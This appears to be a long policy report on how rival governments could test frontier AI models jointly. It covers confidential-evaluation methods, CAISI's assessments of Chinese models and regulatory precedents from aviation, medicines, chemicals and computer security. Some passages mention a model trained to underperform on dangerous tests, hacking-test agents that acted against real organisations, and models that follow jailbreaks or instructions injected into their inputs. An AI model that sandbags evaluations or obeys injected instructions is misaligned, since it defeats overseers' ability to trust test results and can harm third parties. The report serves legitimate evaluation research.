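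The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of tasks. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting any of the attacks. That finding may be more useful to defenders than the comparison with American models, for which the testers had turned the safeguards off.

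Publishing within a week was an achievement, given that the pilot exercise had taken about two months for much simpler tests of a model that was already public. Two institutes that know each other's methods can evidently work quickly, at least when they don't have to wait for a company's permission.

### Interruptions and new partners

Politics still affected the institutes despite their good working relations. In September 2026, the White House sought to review new models before British testers did. Stan quotes its reason as "because they're American companies". The Straits Times interpreted the reversal in October as a softer American stance on international safety work, but the 2024 memorandum would not prevent another change of policy.

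In August 2026 UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. A government would want to see such precautions before lending a partner an unreleased model, because it might share the blame for any damage.

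Britain has meanwhile added partners. UK AISI had worked with France and Canada since 2024. In May 2026 it agreed to work with Australia's institute on best practice and to share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security. The Australian agreement and October's agreement with Canada deal mainly with methods and information, which partners can exchange even when a company or the White House withholds a model.

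### Effects on releases and rules

No joint test is publicly known to have delayed a model, changed its safeguards or led a government to write a rule. The test of o1 perhaps had the best chance of doing so, because OpenAI received the findings before the release. In its safety report on o1, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests but noted that they were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also acknowledged the joint testing of Claude, as part of the company's work with outside experts. Either company may still have fixed something privately because of the tests.

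The Kimi K3 test was even less likely to change a release, because neither government has authority over Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company went on to release the weights. Moonshot had little reason to wait, since the test found that Kimi K3 lagged well behind American models.

The Network's guide refers to the EU's code of practice, which already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guide may help evaluators meet that requirement.

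Testing by a single institute has had more visible practical effects, such as the dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI has found in unreleased models. A second government provides some check on the first's work, as Singapore's corrected mathematics score shows, and adds languages and specialists that one institute lacks. These gains are useful, but a company has no more obligation to act on a joint finding than on one from UK AISI alone.

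To set priorities, evaluators should know before they start which decision their work will inform, who will make it and what result would change it, France's institute suggested in July 2026, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. The Network's exercises do well by this standard because they were meant to inform decisions about how to test, and they did. The tests of Claude, o1 and Kimi K3 do less well because the institutes do not seem to have announced in advance any result that would have led them to act. Even without power over a release, two governments could agree beforehand to both warn hospitals and network operators if a model completed the simulated attack in, say, half of its attempts.

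## Testing a model without revealing its weights or the test questions

American and British testers examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release because the developers were willing to give them access. Rival governments could not count on such access. The developer's government would guard the model's weights, because companies may need its help to stop a determined state from stealing them, according to a RAND finding cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The tester's government would guard its test questions, which may contain dangerous knowledge and lose their value once a developer trains a model on them.

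The two governments could choose among four methods, which the table lists from the easiest to the hardest.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the two sides must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the developer's interface | The tester's questions, in readable form | The model's answers | The developer, who could copy the questions or switch models | Ordinary usage fees |
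| Work on the developer's premises | Questions that the testers bring with them | Answers, and any logs the developer lets the testers take home | The people and equipment in the room | Travel, security checks and staff time |
| Protected computing environment | Encrypted weights and encrypted questions | An agreed score | The maker of the hardware | About 48 times the ordinary cost in a 2025 prototype |
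| Cryptographic proof | The questions, which the developer can usually read | Answers, with proof of which model gave them | The mathematics and the software | Far more computing time than protected hardware |

### Interfaces and visits

When testers question a model through its developer's interface, the developer sees every question, and the testers cannot tell which model is answering. A developer that recognised the test could send the questions to a more cautious version of the model.

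The developer's government can end such a test at any time, as the American order against Mythos and Fable showed in June 2026. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department began to relax the order by letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

Visiting the developer gives testers more control. They could bring the questions on their own computer and connect it to a machine that runs the model and has no link to the outside world. But the model has to read the questions, so they would pass through the developer's machine, where a hidden program might copy them. The developer would worry that the visitors' computer might copy the weights. Each side would want to inspect the other's equipment, and an inspection can also reveal secrets. Two governments might accept these risks for ordinary hacking tasks, but they would be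 unlikely to accept them for classified questions about biological weapons.

### Fingerprints that prevent a swap

Either side might also cheat by changing its files after agreeing to the test. A commitment scheme guards against this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, require that nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find two files with the same hash.

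Suppose that a Chinese institute wants to test an American company's model with 100 secret questions:

1. The company calculates the hash of its weights and publishes it.
2. The institute does the same for its questions and scoring rules.
3. They run the test.
4. Someone calculates both hashes again from the files used in the test and compares them with the published ones.

A hash alone does not hide contents that are easy to guess. An answer key for ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible versions. The company could calculate the hash of every version and see which one matched. The institute can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the hash.

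In the last step, each side normally reveals its file so that the other can check it. Here neither side wants to reveal anything, so they need a person or machine that both trust with the files. A protected environment is one attempt to provide such a machine.

Matching hashes would still leave several things unproved:

- The company may use a different model outside the test.
- The filters and instructions around the model may have changed, since they are not part of the weights.
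- The company may have trained the model to do badly on dangerous tasks.
- The questions may be faulty or unfair.

The two sides can partly deal with unfair questions by sampling. The institute publishes a separate hash for each of the 100 questions, and the company picks 20 at random to read before the test. If ten of the 100 are impossible to answer, the chance that the company sees none of them is:

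(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.10

The company therefore has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The institute then has to retire the 20 questions, and it would probably refuse to include its most dangerous questions in the draw.

A hash check can also be too strict. A compressed copy of a model has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically to the original, so an honest company could fail the check.

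### A sealed computer inside a computer

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer. It encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to look inside. It can also prove which software it is running, a process called remote attestation. Schnabl and colleagues designed a test around these two abilities:

1. The environment starts from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key, with which others can encrypt files, and a private key that stays inside.
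2. The chip signs a statement that contains the public key and a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The developer and the tester check the signature with the chip maker's help, and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends its encrypted weights. The tester sends its encrypted questions and scoring program.
5. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and releases one overall result.
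6. It signs a second statement, which ties the hashes of the weights and questions to that result, and publishes it in a public log.

The design also deals with two of the problems that hashes leave unsolved. If the developer needs to compress the model, the environment can compress it and certify which original the smaller version came from. Customers can later use the model inside another protected environment, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. This protects those customers from being given a different model, but it would not show a foreign government which model an army was running on its own computers.

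Releasing only one result protects the weights and the test questions but makes mistakes hard to find. In the Network's exercises, testers found wrong file names and broken tools by reading the logs. A log from a protected environment could reveal the questions, so the two sides would have to find such faults beforehand, perhaps by rehearsing with harmless questions on a public model.

Schnabl and colleagues also assume that a regulator approves the questions before the test. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so they would need a substitute, such as inspecting a sample of the questions or having a panel of experts from other countries review them. Either would let more people see the secret questions.

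### What the prototype could do

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud service and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge, summaries and harmful requests. The Network's 2024 pilot used a model from the same family about 50 times as large.

| | Protected environment | Ordinary graphics processor |
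|---|---|---|
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Protection itself raised the cost less than the change of processors did. The Amazon system could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, and switching to ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22. The protected environment then roughly doubled it. The knowledge score was lower partly because the researchers had to compress the model to fit it into memory. A government checking whether a model passed a particular threshold would need to know how much of the 7.5-point difference came from the compression.

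Time would be a bigger problem than money. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at their simulated network attack. At the prototype's speed, one attempt would take about 21 months but cost only $5,800. The researchers expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to as little as five times the ordinary cost, but in mid-2025 that protection did not extend across several GPUs working together, which the largest models require.

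Government interest has grown since then. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data that its owners will not hand over. According to CAISI's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. OpenMined had already used protected environments for evaluation by 2023, though Schnabl and colleagues consider that system less general than theirs and harder to reproduce. Neither this research agreement nor the 2025 prototype shows that a frontier model can go through a demanding hacking test this way.

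### Who makes the chip

The main problem between rivals is that both sides have to believe the chip's signature, and faster hardware would not solve it. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the signing key, or a spy agency that obtained one, could produce a valid signature for a computer that secretly copied everything. The prototype requires both sides to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues list alternatives, including systems from Intel and AMD, but these are also American companies. China would have little reason to trust any of them with its secrets, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese chip.

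Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can decide which result to believe. The United States and China, for example, could run it once on an American system and once on a Chinese one. If the results matched, each government could rely on the system it trusted. But the second run would also put the weights and test questions on a second machine, which raises the risk of a leak because a single compromised machine is enough to expose them.

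Even an honest manufacturer can make mistakes that leave a protected environment open to attack. Researchers have found several ways to attack these environments, including by inferring secrets from how a chip behaves while it works. The signed statement identifies the software version, so users can reject a version once they know it is flawed. This helps protect future tests but does not recover stolen weights. The country that hosts the machine also has the best opportunity to tamper with it.

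Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals would trust checking tools more if they developed them together, starting at the lowest possible level of the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measuring methods this way for a nuclear experiment in 1988. Doing the same for AI hardware is harder because designing the tools may require detailed knowledge of each country's chips, which both consider sensitive. A more realistic start would be to test a small public model with harmless questions, so that neither side loses anything if the protection fails.

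### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. The developer would publish a hash of its weights, run the model on its own computers, and return each answer with a proof that it came from those weights. The tester could check the proof on its own computer and would not have to trust a chip maker.

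The developer still has to see the questions, so the proof protects only the weights. Homomorphic encryption, another technique, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it and could in principle hide the questions as well. Both techniques are very slow. Schnabl and colleagues report that one system for proving a model's answers is slower by orders of magnitude. That rules out proving every step of a long hacking test, but a tester might ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random after the test. A developer that had switched models would then risk being caught.

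### Testing open-weight models from abroad

Open-weight models remove most of the difficulty because testers can run them on servers they control, where no foreign company sees the questions. For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to the Chinese companies' interfaces, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI finished the report 22 days after the model's release.

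Testers who run a model themselves can run it badly. CAISI therefore repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it got similar scores. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to offer the same one to customers. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

CAISI has published several such evaluations, and they have found a fairly consistent gap between Chinese and American models.

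| Published | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind the best American models, especially in software and hacking, and much easier to jailbreak |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in hacking to an American model from February |

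In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

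Evaluators who run a model's weights on their own computers can learn where a behaviour comes from. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 12 percent of its Chinese answers and 5 percent of its English ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the model locally, so the censorship appears to be part of the model and not a filter on DeepSeek's website. On a later version of the test, CAISI measured a larger difference between languages for Kimi K2 Thinking, with 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

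The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

It then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's overall score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

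DeepSeek's own figures suggested a delay of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the model also did poorly on a public hacking test.

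CAISI (2026) states that it fixed its list of tests in advance and did not choose tests for their results. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand would let outsiders confirm such a claim. A hash of PortBench would also show that CAISI gave every model the same questions, though Chinese researchers still could not judge whether the questions were fair.

Woodward and Rogoyski's complaint about the Kimi K3 assessment also applies to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, because CAISI again turned off the American models' filters to measure their full ability. But when it measured safeguards, it tested the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese interfaces might give different results. The comparison is fair if the concern is a criminal who downloads GLM-5.2, but it may make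 the model look less safe than it is on Z.ai's website.

The way American officials present the findings would make them harder to use in talks with China. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praised an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The measurements may well be sound, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that CAISI chose its tests to promote American products. A Chinese institute could repeat the public tests, which would be an easy way for the two countries to check whether they measure the same things.

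One-sided testing is also easier for the United States than for China. CAISI can download and study the best open Chinese models without permission. Chinese testers can download gpt-oss, an open-weight model by OpenAI, but they would need an interface, a visit or a protected environment to study the leading American models, which are closed.

Even this advantage depends on Chinese companies' willingness to keep publishing weights promptly. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a reduced set of tests on Kimi K3 before its weights were public. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst told Baptista and Chen that this seemed to be the first time a Chinese laboratory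 had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. If other companies do the same, a foreign institute that tests the downloaded weights could miss the abilities that worry it most, and it would again need the developer's permission to see them.

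## How aviation, medicines, chemicals and computer security came to accept foreign tests

A government that cannot access a frontier model could rely on another government's tests of it. Regulators of aircraft, medicines, chemicals and computer security products already accept foreign tests under standing agreements. They usually accept a specific finding, such as the result of a factory inspection, and still decide for themselves whether to allow the product.

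| Field | What regulators accept | Who vouches for the tester | How long it took | Where it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (United States and China) | Findings that a design meets the importing country's rules | The two aviation authorities, which assess each other | 12 years from agreement to working procedures | The United States had still not certified China's ARJ21 jet in 2024 |
| Medicines (EU and United States) | Factory inspections | Regulators on each side, which assess the other's inspectors | 21 years, including a failed first attempt | Regulators never fully applied the 1998 version |
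| Chemicals (OECD countries and others) | Laboratory safety data | Government inspectors, whom foreign inspectors check in turn | A few years for the first rules, agreed in 1981 | A large American laboratory had faked results in the 1970s, before the common rules |
| Computer security (about 30 countries) | Security certificates | National certification bodies, which foreign experts check | Five years from the first joint work to the 1998 arrangement | Certificates were hard to compare, so members narrowed the arrangement in 2014 |

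### Aircraft

An airliner normally needs approval from its home country's aviation authority and then from the authority of each country that will register it. Under a bilateral airworthiness agreement, the second authority builds on the first one's work and concentrates on new technology, differences between the two countries' rules, and areas where it does not yet trust the first authority.

The United States and China signed the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* on 20 October 2005, but neither had to accept the other's findings at once. The agreement required the US Federal Aviation Administration and its Chinese counterpart, the CAAC, to study each other's standards in six areas, from aircraft design to pilot training. If they found their systems compatible enough in one area, they would write procedures for accepting each other's findings there. Either government could end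 the agreement with 60 days' notice.

The United States and China took 12 years to agree on working procedures for aircraft, according to AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification*. Under the FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), a finding that one authority makes under the other's rules counts as if the other had made it. Chinese engineers who check a Chinese jet for the American market therefore apply American rules, and the FAA's reading prevails if the two sides disagree about what those rules mean. Each authority must tell the other about significant changes to its laws, organisation or methods. The authorities also audit samples of past approvals.

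The FAA (2018) described three routes for aviation products. The importing authority accepts some parts outright. It approves other products within 35 working days, without a technical review, if they raise none of 15 listed safety concerns. The rest go through a technical review with no deadline, and the first product of each type gets a full review.

The FAA's list of concerns in *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) included any technology that was new to the agency. For large airliners, the FAA still wanted more confidence in how the CAAC applied all the rules on flight performance and most of those on design, engines and equipment. American engineers could therefore re-examine almost everything in a Chinese airliner, even though China had an agreement that covered airliners.

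The FAA had already tried to learn how the CAAC worked by carrying out a shadow certification, in which one authority watches another certify an aircraft at home. It began in 2010 with the ARJ21, the Chinese state company Comac's jet with up to 90 seats. According to *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (Wang, 2015), the FAA inspected 53 randomly chosen tests out of more than 300 Chinese tests.

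Govindasamy and Miller (2015) reported in *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* that the FAA and its Chinese counterpart fell out in 2014 over technical and bureaucratic issues. The shadowing stopped early the next year, soon after China certified the jet. People close to Comac suspected that the FAA was delaying partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify that version of the ARJ21 through the exercise. Its aim was to assess the Chinese regulator, but many on the Chinese side seem to have hoped for an American certificate. The jet began carrying passengers in 2016 and, according to Fortune (2024), still had no American certificate in March 2024.

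The United States was also cautious with allies. Before the United States and the EU concluded their own agreement, the FAA audited Europe's aviation regulator in 2005, returned in 2006 and asked to follow some of its certification projects, according to the European Commission (2007).

China has since sought European approval for a larger Comac jet, the C919. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) quoted sources as saying that European pilots were finishing their test flights in July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, but nobody could say when certification would follow. *Le C919 contre l'A320* (Noude, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the CAAC had for months held back the approvals that new Airbus aircraft need to enter service in China, apparently to hurry the Europeans. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval*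 (2026) gave the same explanation for the delays. If these reports are right, a country with a large market can use its own safety approvals to pressure a foreign safety review. China or the United States could do the same with AI if each controlled access to a market that the other's companies wanted.

### The review of the Boeing 737 MAX

Relying on the FAA also turned out to be risky. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other authorities largely based their approvals on its work. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did.

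The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) lists a chairman and 28 members, from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's. The team met three times, for four weeks in total, and spent two of those weeks going through documents held by Boeing. Chinese officials thus helped review an American manufacturer's safety records while the two countries were in a trade war.

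The team found that the FAA had left a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had checked it properly. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA had therefore partly relied on Boeing. AI companies also do most of the testing of their own models, so a government that accepts an American assessment would need to know which parts CAISI itself had checked.

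Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, the rules let the FAA focus on what Boeing had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during certification without updating all the safety documents. AI companies often revise a model after its release, and a foreign government that had accepted a test of the first version could easily miss the combined effect of several small updates.

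In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019), who chaired the review, called it the first time an aviation regulator had voluntarily asked for international peer review and then made it public. He said the team's task was deliberately limited and did not include assigning blame or deciding when the aircraft could fly again. Members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, and Boeing and the FAA could correct factual errors before publication.

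A similar review might suit an AI accident that affected several countries. But the FAA and Boeing had a strong reason to cooperate, because foreign authorities could keep the aircraft grounded for as long as they had doubts. The CAAC, for example, did not clear the MAX until December 2021, more than a year after the FAA. A company whose AI agent had caused damage abroad would have less reason to open its records if foreign governments could not keep its model off their markets.

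### Medicines

Drug regulators inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine is clean and contains what it should. In 1998, the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) that the two sides never fully put the arrangement into effect.

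A second attempt began in 2014. Each side had to decide whether the other's inspectors had the ability, staff and procedures to meet an equivalent standard. The EU, whose team was led by Britain's regulator, had to assess only the FDA, while the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries. FDA staff read inspection reports and written procedures, and watched European inspectors audit one another's agencies. Since inspection reports contain trade secrets, a separate agreement allowed the FDA to share confidential company information with European regulators, according to *MRA*, an article written for drug manufacturers.

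The FDA recognised EU countries as it finished assessing them. It accepted a first group in November 2017 but did not accept Germany until June 2019. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the agreement could lapse if the FDA had not assessed every member state by 15 July 2019. The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of them, on 11 July. The deadline probably helped the FDA finish the assessments, which had taken five years according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

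The agreement now saves work for regulators and companies. FAGG-AFMPS, the Belgian medicines regulator, says that the agencies avoid duplicate inspections and can use their staff elsewhere. European importers no longer have to repeat laboratory tests on medicines made and tested in the United States. But the EU and the United States decide separately whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell.

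Regulators have extended the agreement gradually. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) dates the start of recognition for veterinary medicines to 2023, though the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities only on 29 May 2026. Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, such as those in India, if they judge the risk acceptable. Human vaccines and products made from blood plasma remain outside the agreement for now. Both sides may still inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time.

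AI institutes could copy this gradual approach. If CAISI wanted to accept tests by other members of the Network, it could begin with the two or three institutes it knows best and add the others one by one. It could also start with tests in one area, such as hacking, and leave out biology until the partners had agreed how to protect the test questions.

### Chemicals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the broadest of the four systems, called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* explains that when a participating country assesses a chemical, it must accept safety tests done to common standards in any other participating country. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, have also joined.

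The system has three parts:

- Test guidelines describe how to measure a particular harm. For a test on animals, for example, they set the number of animals, the doses and what the laboratory must record.
- Principles of good laboratory practice cover the way a laboratory organises its work. They require trained staff, suitable equipment and records that let an inspector reconstruct the study years later.
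- Government inspectors visit the laboratories and audit finished studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically evaluate each national inspection programme.

The second and third parts were largely a response to a scandal. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had tested many drugs and pesticides for their manufacturers, had made up results. A jury convicted three of the company's former managers in 1983. A good test method is of little use if the laboratory doesn't carry it out, and a regulator who sees only the final report may not notice.

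Governments must accept the data, but they need not accept the conclusions that another government draws from them. In 2018, for instance, the EU banned almost all outdoor use of three common insecticides that the United States continued to allow. The obligation is easier to accept because each government can still reach its own conclusions. Japan could likewise accept a Canadian finding that an AI model completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and still disagree with Canada about whether that is dangerous.

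The latest estimate of the savings dates from 2019. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, gives the calculation:

€317,870,000 saved − €8,835,000 in costs = €309,035,000 a year

This is about 75 percent more than the OECD's previous estimate of €177 million, which used data from 2006 to 2008. The system also spares 32,702 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals. The new estimate includes savings from related work, such as common report formats and computer methods that replace some tests, although the OECD sometimes credits the whole sum to the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Much of the data came from surveys of the companies that benefit, but the savings exceed the costs by so much that the system would be worthwhile even if they were considerably exaggerated.

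Governments could not yet expect savings on that scale from AI testing. The chemicals system saves money because many countries would otherwise each require the same expensive study. Few governments require any particular test of a frontier model, so there is little duplication to remove.

### Computer security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. American, Canadian and European agencies began merging their national standards into the Common Criteria in 1993. Five countries agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates under the standard, and membership later grew to about 30. China adopted the standard at home without joining the arrangement.

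The manufacturer writes down what its product is supposed to protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory, which the manufacturer usually pays, checks those claims. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate, which the other members recognise. A country that wants to issue certificates has to let foreign experts watch it carry out an evaluation, much as the FAA watched the CAAC. The experts check established certification bodies again at least every five years. Some members accept others' certificates without issuing their own.

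Most companies had no legal duty to get a certificate, but they wanted one because governments preferred or required certified products for their own use. From 2002 the United States generally required certified products for systems that handled national security information. AI institutes without power over model releases could gain influence in the same way if their governments bought only models that had passed an agreed test.

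Certificates did not all mean the same thing. The standard has seven assurance levels, and members originally recognised the first four automatically. A level describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how well the product resists attack. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate, based on requirements that assumed well-managed systems and users who were not hostile. Microsoft kept finding and fixing serious flaws in it after that.

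Manufacturers could describe their products' defences in their own way, so two firewalls certified at the same level might have passed different tests. Laboratories in different countries did not always examine products equally closely. An evaluation at level 4 could take a year or more, by which time the manufacturer might have replaced the product.

In 2014 the members narrowed automatic recognition to certificates that stay within the first two levels or follow a collaborative protection profile. Such a profile sets out the security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as software that encrypts a hard disk. Experts from governments, companies and laboratories write it together. The members wanted evaluations that different laboratories could reproduce, that had a reasonable cost, and that were finished before the product was out of date.

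The members therefore gave up some formal recognition to get comparable results. Countries that trusted each other more could still accept more of each other's certificates. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise high-level certificates for products such as smart cards, because their experts had worked out in detail how to attack these products.

### Four conditions and how far AI meets them

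All four systems depend on a settled test, a vetted tester, a regulator with authority and a way to suspend trust. AI does not fully meet any of these conditions, though it is closer to meeting some than others.

Testing methods are least settled for the most serious AI dangers, and the Network's guide omits most of those dangers. Chemical regulators can agree on doses and measurements in advance, while AI testers can still change a model's score by rewriting the prompt. Even well-established rules can miss a new danger. Hart warned that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe if its systems interact in ways the rule writers did not foresee.

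The history of the Common Criteria suggests starting with something narrow. Canada and Japan would struggle to agree on a certificate that a model is "safe", but they could write a profile for one question, such as whether an open-weight model can complete a particular simulated attack. The profile would fix the number of attempts, the limit on text and the tools available. It would need an expiry date, because settings that suit this year's models may not suit next year's.

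No outside body accredits AI institutes as testers of frontier models. The Network's joint exercises give little evidence of how well most members could run a test alone, but members could find out by observing one another's tests. For example, Japanese experts could follow a Canadian evaluation from the choice of tasks to the final score, read the logs and repeat a sample of the results. The same exercise with China would be harder to arrange because the Chinese bodies that test models are separate from those that regulate them. The two sides would also need to agree at the start on what a successful exercise would lead to, or they might repeat the misunderstanding over the ARJ21.

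Checking the institute is more practical than checking each test. The FDA spent five years assessing European inspectors, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. An assessment of an institute could cover many models if it remained valid for several years. New abilities would still need special attention, just as the FAA kept the right to look closely at any technology it had not seen before.

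Countries differ most in how much legal authority their agencies have. The FAA can keep an aircraft out of service in the United States, but CAISI and UK AISI have no such power over models. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the EU have more legal authority over developers. When tests are mandatory, companies also have a reason to support recognition of foreign results, because a manufacturer that must pass the same test in two countries benefits if the second accepts the first's result. The EU might therefore be a better place to begin than the United States. If the European Commission accepted British evaluations as part of the evidence its rules require, a developer could save some work by giving UK AISI access to its models.

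Governments can already stop trusting a foreign AI test, since nothing obliges them to accept one, but they have no way to do so in stages. An American drug inspector who doubts a European colleague's report can visit the factory, and the FAA can review one part of a Chinese aircraft more closely without ending the whole agreement. An AI agreement could similarly give each side the right to repeat a test, or to suspend one type of test while the two institutes investigate a problem.

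Suspending trust is also less effective if no one can withdraw a product already in use. Authorities grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but they could not withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A government that relied on a foreign test of such a model and later found a mistake in the test could only warn the likely victims. It would be safer to start by recognising foreign tests of closed models, or to require a second institute to repeat the most important tests before an open-weight release.

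A government that relies on another country's tests also needs to know when something has gone wrong. The 737 MAX team recommended that the FAA share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after an accident. An agreement to accept AI tests would need to require the same kind of sharing. Suppose CAISI assessed a model as unable to break into hospital networks, and the model then broke into hospital networks in Ohio. A government that had relied on the assessment would need to hear about it before the same thing happened in its own country.

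## How nuclear rivals shared safety knowledge and measured together

Regulators who accept each other's tests of aircraft and medicines mostly work for governments on good terms. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at one of its most secret test sites, even though the two countries had built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to use against each other. This Joint Verification Experiment is probably the closest precedent for rival governments testing the same AI model.

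### A limit on explosions and a dispute over measuring them

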